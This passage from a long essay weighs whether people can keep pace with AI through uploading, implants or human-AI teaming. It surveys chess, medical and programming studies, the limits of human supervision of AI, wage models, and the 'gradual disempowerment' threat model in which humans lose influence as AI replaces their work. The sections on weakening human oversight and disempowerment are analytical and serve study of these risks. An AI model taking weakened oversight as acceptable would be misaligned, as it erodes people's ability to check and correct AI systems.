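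Chalmers bases his argument for optimism on gradual uploading. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, and after 100 months none of the original remains. It seems odd to say any one operation killed him, so the man at the end seems to be Dave. This has the form of a sorites argument, and Chalmers acknowledges that Dave might survive to a smaller degree with each operation. But he thinks an unbroken stream of consciousness is very strong evidence that a person has survived. He adds that if gradually replacing a brain's matter killed people, ordinary life might be killing everyone, since the body replaces much of that matter over the years.

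The comparison between gradual uploading and the body's ordinary replacement of its material is weaker than it looks. The body replaces living material with more living material, so the organism continues, while gradual uploading shrinks the living part of the brain until it is gone. Someone who thinks that people are organisms can therefore accept ordinary replacement and still say that Dave dies, without having to say in which month.

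Chalmers then imagines the replacement taking hours instead of months, and then seconds, until it is almost the same as an instant destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He leans towards optimism about surviving a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before undergoing one.

### Schneider's objection

In *Mind design*, an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider imagines a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells a chip for savant-level mathematics and another that lets customers experience their loved ones' innermost thoughts. Turner and Schneider add a package called Merge, which enhances the customer's mind and moves all of it to the cloud over five years. A customer hoping to become superintelligent needs to know whether she will still exist after those five years, because she will die if Merge removes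 something essential to her.

What she should do depends on what a person is. If she is essentially her brain, Merge kills her. If she is a soul, she needs reason to think the soul will move to the cloud with her mind. If she is a pattern of memories and character, she might survive, but radical changes to either could break the continuity. And if there are no selves, as the Buddha and Hume suggested, there is no self that could survive or die, and she can decide on other grounds.

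Turner and Schneider reject the popular idea that the mind is a program that any hardware can run. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. An advocate of uploading could reply that the mind is a particular running copy of the program, which also exists in time and causes things to happen. But this reply gives up much of the original idea's appeal, since a second computer running the same program would then be running a second mind.

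Because the dispute is old and far from resolved, they recommend what Schneider calls "metaphysical humility". They say regulators should require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the debate, just as drug companies must disclose side effects. They also provisionally advise people to avoid enhancements that replace brain tissue and choose biological ones instead.

Schneider has been much less cautious elsewhere. In Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, she says of an upload that "it wouldn't be you" and calls uploading suicide. Futurism's *Scientist* reports that she wrote in the Financial Times that merging with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind", in response to Musk's hopes for Neuralink. Her more cautious position is easier to defend, because her arguments show only that nobody knows whether the person would survive. Her warning would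 apply to a series of upgrades that took over more and more of a person's thinking, but not to Neuralink's present implant, which reads signals from the brain and replaces none of it.

### Keeping pace or remaining oneself

An upload might keep pace with AI, but it may not be the person who chose to upload. She would certainly still be herself if she kept her living brain, but then she might fall behind.

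People who believe that psychological continuity preserves identity think the upload would be the same person. Chalmers agrees when the uploading is gradual. Kurzweil has less reason to worry about the question when he hopes for the success of a human-technology civilisation rather than any one person's survival.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. One likely reason is that an emulation must imitate billions of neurons to think, while engineers can design an AI to use its computing power on the task itself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, however, argues that an uploaded human would be extremely powerful, because she could think fast and modify her own mind. She might need to do both to keep up with AI. An accountant running 1,000 times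 faster could do a year's work, or 2,000 hours, in two hours, but she would still make the same mistakes. If she rebuilt her mind to avoid them, she would weaken the continuity that the optimists rely on. Chalmers thinks she could survive even this if she changed one component at a time, with each stage continuous with the last.

Musk and Pearce dispute the claim that a living brain must fall behind AI. Musk trusts in implants, and Pearce expects people to rewrite their own genes. Turner and Schneider prefer biological enhancement because it carries less risk to the self, which would be a good reason even if it never let anyone match AI.

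A person could try to avoid the dilemma by keeping her brain and also copying her mind onto a computer. She would survive, and the copy could compete. But if the copy is someone else, she has gained an ally who shares her values and memories but is no more capable herself than before.

Gradual uploading offers a better chance of remaining the same person and becoming fast enough to compete, but it needs robots that can replace living neurons, and nobody has built one. All the connectomes researchers have made so far come from dead tissue. Anyone who had to upload in time to compete would probably have only destructive uploading available, which even Chalmers is hesitant about.

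## Does adding a person to an AI system improve it, and for how long?

Many people already work with AI systems every day, and their results are the nearest existing test of merging people with AI. They connect through a screen and a keyboard instead of an electrode, and a closer link might work better. But if a person who can read an AI's answers and overrule them doesn't improve its results, advocates of merging need to explain what a faster connection would add.

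An employer who already has a chatbot wants to know whether it augments her lawyers and whether a lawyer using it does better than the chatbot alone. Researchers say a team has synergy when it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

### Chess

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each man had a computer as his partner. They drew 3–3. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The machines did the calculating for both men, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer helped him.

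In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest machines. Kasparov wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with ratings of 1685 and 1398, about a thousand points below a typical grandmaster. They used three computers and beat teams of grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to analyze the right positions deeply.

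Even then, the advantage was limited. A team running Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. There were eight such tournaments by 2008, with $132,000 in prizes, according to Ozymandias (2019), a player who posts under that name. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from these tournaments with 849 by computers in the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entrants produced 42 of the 50 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But freestyle entrants' mistakes were large enough to make their average error slightly higher than the computers'.

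By 2014 the advantage was smaller. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a tournament Nickel directed, in which 30 entrants chose each round whether to play as a "centaur" (a person with computers) or let a program play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs led the programs 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. That is an edge of about 40 rating points, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. The centaurs also had the first move in 54 of the 96 games.

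Nickel thought that people could still help by comparing programs that disagreed and by steering a game towards an opponent's weaknesses. But people lost time operating the software and sometimes trusted it too much. In one game a centaur missed a winning attack because his programs rated the position a draw. His opponent had been watching a different program and had seen the danger.

The next large event took place in 2017. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of the results, Ozymandias agreed that a centaur played better than a program but called the gap between the top two players and the best programs negligible. Ozymandias wrote that playing as a centaur had become "more a question of style than one of strength". Another participant, Thomas Zipproth, wrote that so many games now ended in draws that mouse slips and lost connections could decide the standings.

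People remained useful a little longer in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any software. In 2017, Jon Edwards won a game with a move that people and programs had both overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Edwards (2023) says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that engines using neural networks then arrived and changed everything within two years. He won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them thanks to an opponent's clerical error. The Washington Times (2016) had already reported that 87% of the games in the 28th final were draws. Uski (2023) reports in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that the first 55 games to finish in that final were all draws, and that the first nine wins came only after one of the players had died.

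The human contribution to human-computer chess teams was plain in 2005, small in 2014 and hard to detect by 2017. Kasparov considered computers too strong for a contest with people after 2004, so the team outlasted the unaided player by about a decade. The draws make the later results harder to interpret. If the best programs play almost perfectly, a person has nothing left to improve, and a stronger player cannot show that he is stronger. People might be able to contribute for longer in fields without this limit, such as medicine or physics.

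Computers have also taken over the human's job in centaur chess of choosing between programs. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger one and found that in principle the pair could beat either member, which supports the idea that a weaker partner can still contribute. But when Shoresh trained a neural network to decide which partner to follow, it chose better than a chess expert.

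### Experiments up to 2023

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that few looked at collaboration between people and AI. Evidence from other tasks comes mainly from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

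Each result is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). On this scale, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better partner working alone. If a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, a team would score about 2.3 points below its better partner.

Teams fell 0.27 short of the better partner on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams did better on creative work because it mixes inspiration, which people supplied, with routine filling-in, which AI did well.

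Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, teams did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one experiment from the collection, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 90%. When the same researchers repeated the experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

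These results come from older systems. Most were classifiers that made one kind of prediction, and none came close to the models of 2026. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, also notes that the losses disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023. At the time, people could still hope that better AI would make better human-AI teams.

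### Experiments with generative AI

So far, teams of people and generative AI have done worse on average than the better partner working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams did 0.53 better than people alone. Only 171 of the results also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and there teams did 0.35 worse than the better partner. The margins of error for the earlier and newer figures overlap, so the figures do not show that teams have become worse.

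AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the totals may contain mistakes. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams because researchers pick the better partner after seeing the scores, so luck tends to raise that partner's score but not the team's. This bias may explain part of the shortfall, but it is unlikely to hide a large gain.

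Some of the clearest trials involved doctors. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those with only their usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, a task with fewer clear right answers. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

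Patients may add even less than doctors. In a 2026 Nature Medicine study, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who relied on whatever they would normally use at home. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others did not follow up correct suggestions.

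Swedish breast screening shows a better way to combine people and AI. In a trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the rest, instead of two reading every image. In 2025 the researchers reported that this method found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show that the radiologists were necessary. But it fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that teams do better when people and AI handle different parts of a task.

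Human and AI forecasts can be combined without either side having to judge the other's answer. In a study of 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that people predicted events 24% to 28% more accurately with an AI assistant than with an older model that offered no forecasts. Later that year, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater reported that their AI forecaster was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, which mostly reflected human traders. But they found that a weighted average of the AI's forecasts and the market prices was more accurate than the prices alone.

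Averaging a person's forecast with an AI's works because the two make different mistakes. If each misses by about 10 points and their errors are unrelated, the average misses by about 7. If the AI improves until it misses by only 2 points, a plain average misses by about 5, which is worse than the AI alone. The best mixture gives the person's forecast less than 4% of the weight and improves on the AI by about 2%, which is hardly worth waiting for the person's forecast.

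There is less evidence on research. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who were developing ideas for new products. Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37, and pairs with AI by 0.39. Adding a second person helped someone working without AI but added almost nothing for someone who already had it. The experiment did not test AI working alone.

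METR, the nonprofit that tracks time horizons, ran the best-known experiment in programming. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI. METR did not trust this estimate, because the margin of error was wide and many developers had declined to submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

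### What AI companies say about their own research

Two leading AI companies published figures in 2026 on how much people still contribute to their AI research. In September, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

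Both companies measured themselves, and no outsider has repeated either measurement. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. The companies also sell these systems and have told the public that AI is advancing quickly, so they benefit from reporting a high figure. Even honest people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as METR's developers were.

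Even taken at face value, the two figures describe different things. A person may intervene because the agent is stuck, because it is heading for a poor result, or because company rules require approval. The first two kinds of intervention improve the work, but the third may only delay it. Estimating how long people will remain useful requires separate counts of these cases, which neither company's headline figure provides.

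### The slowest part

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining part comes to dominate the time. If a share *h* of the work has to pass through a person at human speed, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and a person must spend 5 of them making decisions. Even if machines could do the other 95 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 5 hours, so it could go at most 20 times faster.

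| Machine's speed on its part | Overall speed-up if 5% needs a person | Overall speed-up if 1% needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 |

If people do 5% of the work, a machine that is 1,000 times faster than a person finishes a project only slightly sooner than one that is 100 times faster. This is a good argument for enhancement, because once the machines are fast, nearly all the remaining time is human time, and doubling the person's speed would almost double the speed of the whole project. A few years earlier, when people did most of the work and machines sped up little of it, the same enhancement would have been no more useful than hiring an assistant.

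But a company can lift the limit much further by taking the person out. It can also keep her but ask her to approve only one decision in five, for example, which would cut her share from 5% to 1%. Several people can sometimes review different parts at once, but not when each decision depends on the one before. A rival that accepted less human control would move faster, and the pressure to follow it would resemble the pressure on Ana and Bea to get implants. Enhancement would have to speed people up as fast as machines improved just to keep the gap from growing.

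Amdahl's law concerns time, whereas Hans Moravec's point about hybrid minds, which Kurzweil relayed, concerns each part's share of the thinking. A hybrid that began as half machine would be more than 99.999% machine after the machine part doubled 17 times. A hybrid that began as 1% machine would pass that level after 24 doublings, so a smaller start only delays the result.

The person in the hybrid could supply a thousandth of a percent of the thinking and still set the goals, which is the role that Musk imagines for people. A judge similarly contributes few of the words in a long trial but decides the outcome. However, Moravec's calculation shows that the person could not check the other 99.999% of the thinking herself, so she would have to rely on summaries written by the machine part.

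In the 100-hour project with machines 100 times faster, the person accounts for 84% of the time the project takes, and in Moravec's hybrid the person does almost none of the thinking. Unless the person's judgement improved the result, competitors could work faster without one and lose little quality.

### Is supervising enough?

Many people reply that people do not have to outperform AI, only supervise it. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes a long time to solve a Sudoku but only a minute to check the solution, and software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line.

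The reply is right about work of that kind. For most work, the supervisor has to notice mistakes by judgement, so her value depends on how many the AI makes. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A supervisor spots and corrects 80% of its wrong answers, but also mistakenly replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. She fixes 80 answers and spoils 45, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93.5%. If a new model gets 990 right and her skill is unchanged, she fixes 8 and spoils about 50, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 95%. At these rates, she begins to do harm once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time.

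That may be part of why teams lose to strong AI in the experiments. A human supervisor can still be useful, though. If the AI designs bridges, approving a bad design may be a hundred times worse than rejecting a good one, so the eight bad designs she catches would matter far more than the 50 good ones she rejects. Those needless rejections do even less harm if they only trigger a second review. Supervision can therefore remain useful after people can no longer compete with AI, wherever mistakes do great harm and checks take little effort, as long as the supervisor keeps spotting 80% of the errors.

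Evidence that people rely too much on AI makes that hard to count on. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already had 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who saw deliberate errors in some of the AI's advice scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for those who saw advice without those errors. In the paper *Confirmation bias*, people judged answers from an AI that they knew was sometimes wrong. After searching the web to check, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. The paper also re-examines earlier, more hopeful experiments and finds that their supervisors probably did well because they knew things the AI did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

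Erler and Müller want AI advisers to justify every recommendation in detail. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by a wider margin when the AI explained its answers, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such patterns do not establish causes. A clear explanation can help a person find an error, but it can also convince her that a wrong answer is right.

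People may also lose the skills they need to supervise AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the drop. If the AI was the cause, it took only months to affect doctors who had each done more than 2,000 procedures.

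Relying on AI is riskier for beginners, because they may never acquire the skill. In a January 2026 study for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a person supervising an AI programmer most needs to do. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

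The design of an AI tool affects how well people later perform without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students one of two AI tutors, or none, for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse when they later sat an exam alone. The other tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm. Erler and Müller describe a similar proposal for moral advice, in which an AI asks its user Socratic questions and leaves her to reach the conclusion.

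Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, lists the gradual loss of skill among the reasons teams underperform, but concludes that people should integrate AI more closely. Tong argues that lasting gains will come when AI works as part of the person's own thinking. This is another form of the merging argument, and it has the same problem as Clark's conditions for an extended mind, because a person who accepts an AI's answers automatically is not checking them.

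Airlines deal with a milder loss of skill by having pilots use simulators to practise manoeuvres that the autopilot normally handles. Hospitals and software companies could do the same, for instance by having doctors do one colonoscopy in five without AI. That would take some time, doctors might miss some growths, and companies under pressure to move faster would be tempted to drop the practice. The problem is urgent in AI research because the people who now supervise Claude and OpenAI's agents learned the work before an AI could do it for them, and their successors may not have had that experience.

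## What would competing with AI do to enhanced people?

Suppose an implant far more effective than any enhancement available today made an accountant ten times as productive. She would still be competing with AI systems, and her pay would depend on the price of their work.

### What an enhanced worker would earn

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models wages once AI can do all valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. Each task in the model takes a certain amount of computing, and the total supply of computing keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy and advancing science. He calls work supplementary if people value it but the economy can grow without more of it, and suggests that the arts, hospitality and judging court cases may be supplementary.

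Restrepo shows that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Trade theory might seem to predict that people and machines would each specialise in what they do relatively well. But if only people produced energy, its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until it paid to put computers on the job too. Once computers share a job, a worker is worth the computing she saves her employer:

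wage = price of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to do her work

If $50 of computing could do an hour of the accountant's work, no firm would pay her $60 an hour, and if one firm paid her $40, another would offer more. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them, because firms would otherwise automate their jobs as well. Fortune (2026) summarises the paper as saying that AI won't replace most human work because that work isn't important enough. Such jobs might last, but their pay could not rise above the cost of automating them.

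Under this formula, an enhanced accountant who does ten times as much work saves ten times as much computing, so her pay rises to $500 an hour. But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had been falling five- to tenfold a year. If the cost of replacing the accountant fell that fast, her pay would fall with it.

| Years after the enhancement | Hourly pay if the cost falls fivefold a year | Hourly pay if it falls tenfold a year |
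|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 | $100 | $50 |
| 2 | $20 | $5 |
| 3 | $4 | $0.50 |

Her pay would fall back to $50 after 17 months in one case and 12 in the other. To stay at $500, she would need another tenfold enhancement every 12 to 17 months. In practice she would leave accounting for other work long before her pay reached 50 cents, but the enhancement would no longer earn her anything in accounting.

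Zhu (2026) disputes that the price per task is falling in this way. A benchmark score is a poor guide to the cost of a whole job, partly because newer models often do much more computing before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising. If the cost of replacing the accountant only halved each year, her gain would last about three years and four months, which is still less time than Musk would want to spend testing implants on patients before offering them to healthy people.

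The table applies Restrepo's formula to the years of transition and is not his own forecast. In the long run he models, the price of computing and the amount of computing each task needs both become constant, so a tenfold enhancement would permanently raise pay tenfold. Enhancement therefore protects a worker's income least while AI is improving quickly, when people are most likely to feel they need enhancement, and most after AI has stopped getting cheaper.

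Even a permanent tenfold rise in pay would give enhanced people little influence over the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 calculations a second, and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total, and labour's share of income could be no larger. If everyone became ten times as productive, the limit would rise to one part in 10^25. This prospect is very distant, since he puts present computers at about 10^21, less than a thousandth of what all human brains together supply even on the lower estimates. But labour's share would shrink whatever the exact numbers, because enhancement raises human output once while computing power keeps growing.

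### Which enhancements would keep their value

In Restrepo's model, people do best in whichever of their tasks takes the most computing to replicate. An implant that made someone a thousand times faster at arithmetic would add nothing to her pay, because a calculator does arithmetic with almost no computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this to physical work. Perception, movement and handling objects take machines a lot of computing, while mathematics and logic take comparatively little. If some essential physical tasks continue to need enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time, and labour could keep a real share of the economy. An enhancement that sped up reasoning would then improve a worker at tasks that take machines little computing. Steadier hands or a stronger back might hold their value longer, at least until robots improve.

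*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, contrary to Restrepo, that the bottleneck on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI does, and that an economy that adds AI workers without adding human checkers will produce more and more output that looks valuable but isn't. If this is right, an enhancement that made people better at catching errors could keep its value even as AI got cheaper. But the person would have to improve at checking as fast as the AI improved at the work. Otherwise, they would do more harm than good by overruling correct answers.

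Wages may also rise before they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that automation first raises wages by making the remaining human work more productive, then lowers them once machines can do most tasks. An accountant who bought an implant when wages were near their peak could easily mistake AI's effect on her pay for the implant's.

How suddenly pay falls depends on what is holding automation back. Restrepo describes two transitions. In the first, software can already do the work but computing is scarce, so firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, and workers have time to move. In the second, computing is plentiful but firms are waiting for software that can do the job. Until it arrives, people with the missing skill earn a premium because nobody else can supply it, and the premium disappears as soon as a program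 can. Anyone who paid for an enhancement during the second transition would be betting that programmers would fail to automate the skill it improved.

Restrepo does offer some reassurance by proving that total wages would never fall below their level before advanced AI. He argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that would raise total output, an efficient economy would already have such a zone, so their present work must be worth at least as much as what they would produce there.

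The proof covers workers as a group, so the accountant could lose while plumbers gain. It also assumes computing and human skill are the only scarce things. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help to supply more land and energy, and that people would earn more from owning them. Someone who rents her home and has no savings would get little of that income. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns in a book that cheap machine labour could push wages below the poverty line. Both men could be right, because workers' total income could be high while many people earn very little.

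### What competition would select for

Enhancement might let people change their motives as well as their abilities. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered where that could lead by imagining a population of minds, such as uploads, that can copy and edit themselves and must compete for resources. Natural selection would act on these minds much faster than it does on bodies. The minds that earned the most would leave the most copies, and any feature of a mind that used more resources than it brought in would gradually disappear.

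In one of his scenarios, some minds like to play, make art and talk to friends, while others do nothing but work. Suppose both kinds start in equal numbers and put everything they earn into making copies. The workers double every year. The players spend 30% of their time enjoying themselves, so they grow by only 70% a year. After 30 years the players would have multiplied about eight million times over, yet they would make up less than 1% of the population. Their shrinking share would not have harmed them so far, since each of them would still be enjoying life. But once the computers ran out, a new mind would need the hardware of an existing one, and the workers could always outbid the players for it.

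In Bostrom's other scenario, consciousness itself could disappear. A mind might outsource arithmetic to a specialised program instead of keeping the ability, just as a firm outsources its bookkeeping. If it also outsourced planning, language and memory, only a network of programs trading with one another might remain. The network could be more intelligent than any person and still include nobody who experiences anything. Bostrom did not claim to know that this would happen. It depends on whether being conscious is the most efficient way to do the work, which nobody knows.

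Natural selection produced people who play, joke and fall in love, but competition among enhanced minds might not preserve these habits. Bostrom argues that many of them probably began as displays that were hard to fake, such as dancing well to show health or being witty to show intelligence. Minds that could show one another their code, or a trusted inspector's report on it, would not need such displays. Play also helps people learn and invent, which is a better reason to hope that some of it would survive. But selection would preserve only as much play as gave a competitive advantage, which might be much less than anyone now would want.

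The argument depends on how far minds can change. Robin Hanson, the critic of Harari, imagined a similar world in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected most emulations to be copies of a few hundred or so very productive people and to work most of the time for low wages. He thought they would still have human feelings, because engineers would not understand an emulated brain well enough to make more than slight adjustments. On his assumptions, competition selects among human characters but leaves human nature roughly intact. It would remove human nature only if engineers could redesign minds thoroughly, and people would need that much control to match purpose-built AI. Enhancement that made people more competitive would therefore also expose more of their nature to selection.

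### Losing influence without changing

People could also lose out without altering their minds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People steer these systems openly by voting and buying, and less visibly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and she has the money because she does useful work herself. In the United States, labour has earned about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending.

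If AI took over the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and their choices as consumers would count for less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on any AI seeking power or on a sudden leap in its abilities. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that didn't.

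They distinguish two outcomes, which resemble the two stages of the players' decline. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Restrepo's guarantee about wages fails in this second case.

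Bostrom's scenario requires minds that people can copy and edit, a long period of open competition, and no authority strong enough to change the rules of that competition. The scenario from Kulveit's group requires only ordinary people and AI that keeps improving until it can replace them nearly everywhere, so it depends on much less new technology. In that scenario, enhancement could help if it made people good enough that firms and governments still needed them, because people would then keep their hidden influence over those institutions. Enhancement would not help in this way in Bostrom's scenario, because it produces the minds that selection acts on.

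But Kulveit and colleagues also describe how, once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in people who can do it, which makes the takeover more likely. This would work against enhancement, since an employer who doubted that accountants had much of a future would be unlikely to pay for their implants.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The objection is fair, since a recession, a war or a technical obstacle could halt progress for years. But it weakens the case for enhancement just as much, because people would have less need to keep up with machines that had stopped improving.

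It is also hard to show that disempowerment would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Depending on a machine does not by itself meet that test. People depend completely on the electricity grid, but they can still vote out a government that runs it badly.

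People who merge with AI might not notice that they have lost their own values. *Who's in Charge* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A person in such a team may act effectively on values that are not really her own, because the AI has influenced what she wants. If these teams win because they are efficient, important work will drift away from human values even though a human is involved in all of it. A person merged with AI is the closest kind of team. She might outperform every unenhanced rival, but neither she nor they could easily tell whose aims she was pursuing.

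### Would the winners still have what people value?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks creating post-persons would be wrong, also objects to radical enhancement for a reason that does not depend on moral status. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he defends moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to the present human range, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. He argues that more ability is not always worth more to the person who has it.

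Agar takes some of his examples from sport. A car can cover the distance of a marathon in a fraction of the time, but spectators still admire someone who runs it in just over two hours because they can imagine what the run was like and how hard it was. They could not imagine a radically enhanced runner's experience in the same way, so she would seem to them more like the car. Agar thinks radical enhancement would also distance people from their own pasts. Someone who had changed enormously might remember her old achievements and friendships but no longer care about them, and so lose much of what gave her life its shape.

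A critic can object that children also grow out of what they care about, and that this is no reason for them not to grow up. Agar can answer that growing up is part of the life human beings already value, and that adults usually keep some attachment to their childhood. He can also accept that posthumans might have good lives and value them highly, while holding that people now have good reason not to want to become them.

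Agar's reasons apply better to a person's own pursuits than to work judged by its results. A patient wants the surgeon who will cure her, even if she cannot imagine how the surgeon thinks. Competition with AI is also about results. Moderate enhancement might preserve what people value, but embryo selection that added seven IQ points, or an implant that matched speech, would not keep them level with AI. If Agar is right, people who want to stay recognisably human will need some protection that doesn't depend on outcompeting AI.

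Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, argues in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) that Altman's proposed merger of humans with AI would itself be human extinction. Torres points out that Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that the most extreme form of the merger would be uploading brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. Two years later, Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so that someone could digitise them. If everyone became software, Torres argues, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, just as if machines had killed everyone. Torres adds that most people would not choose this life, and that the billionaires who controlled the technology would probably not offer it to most of those who did.

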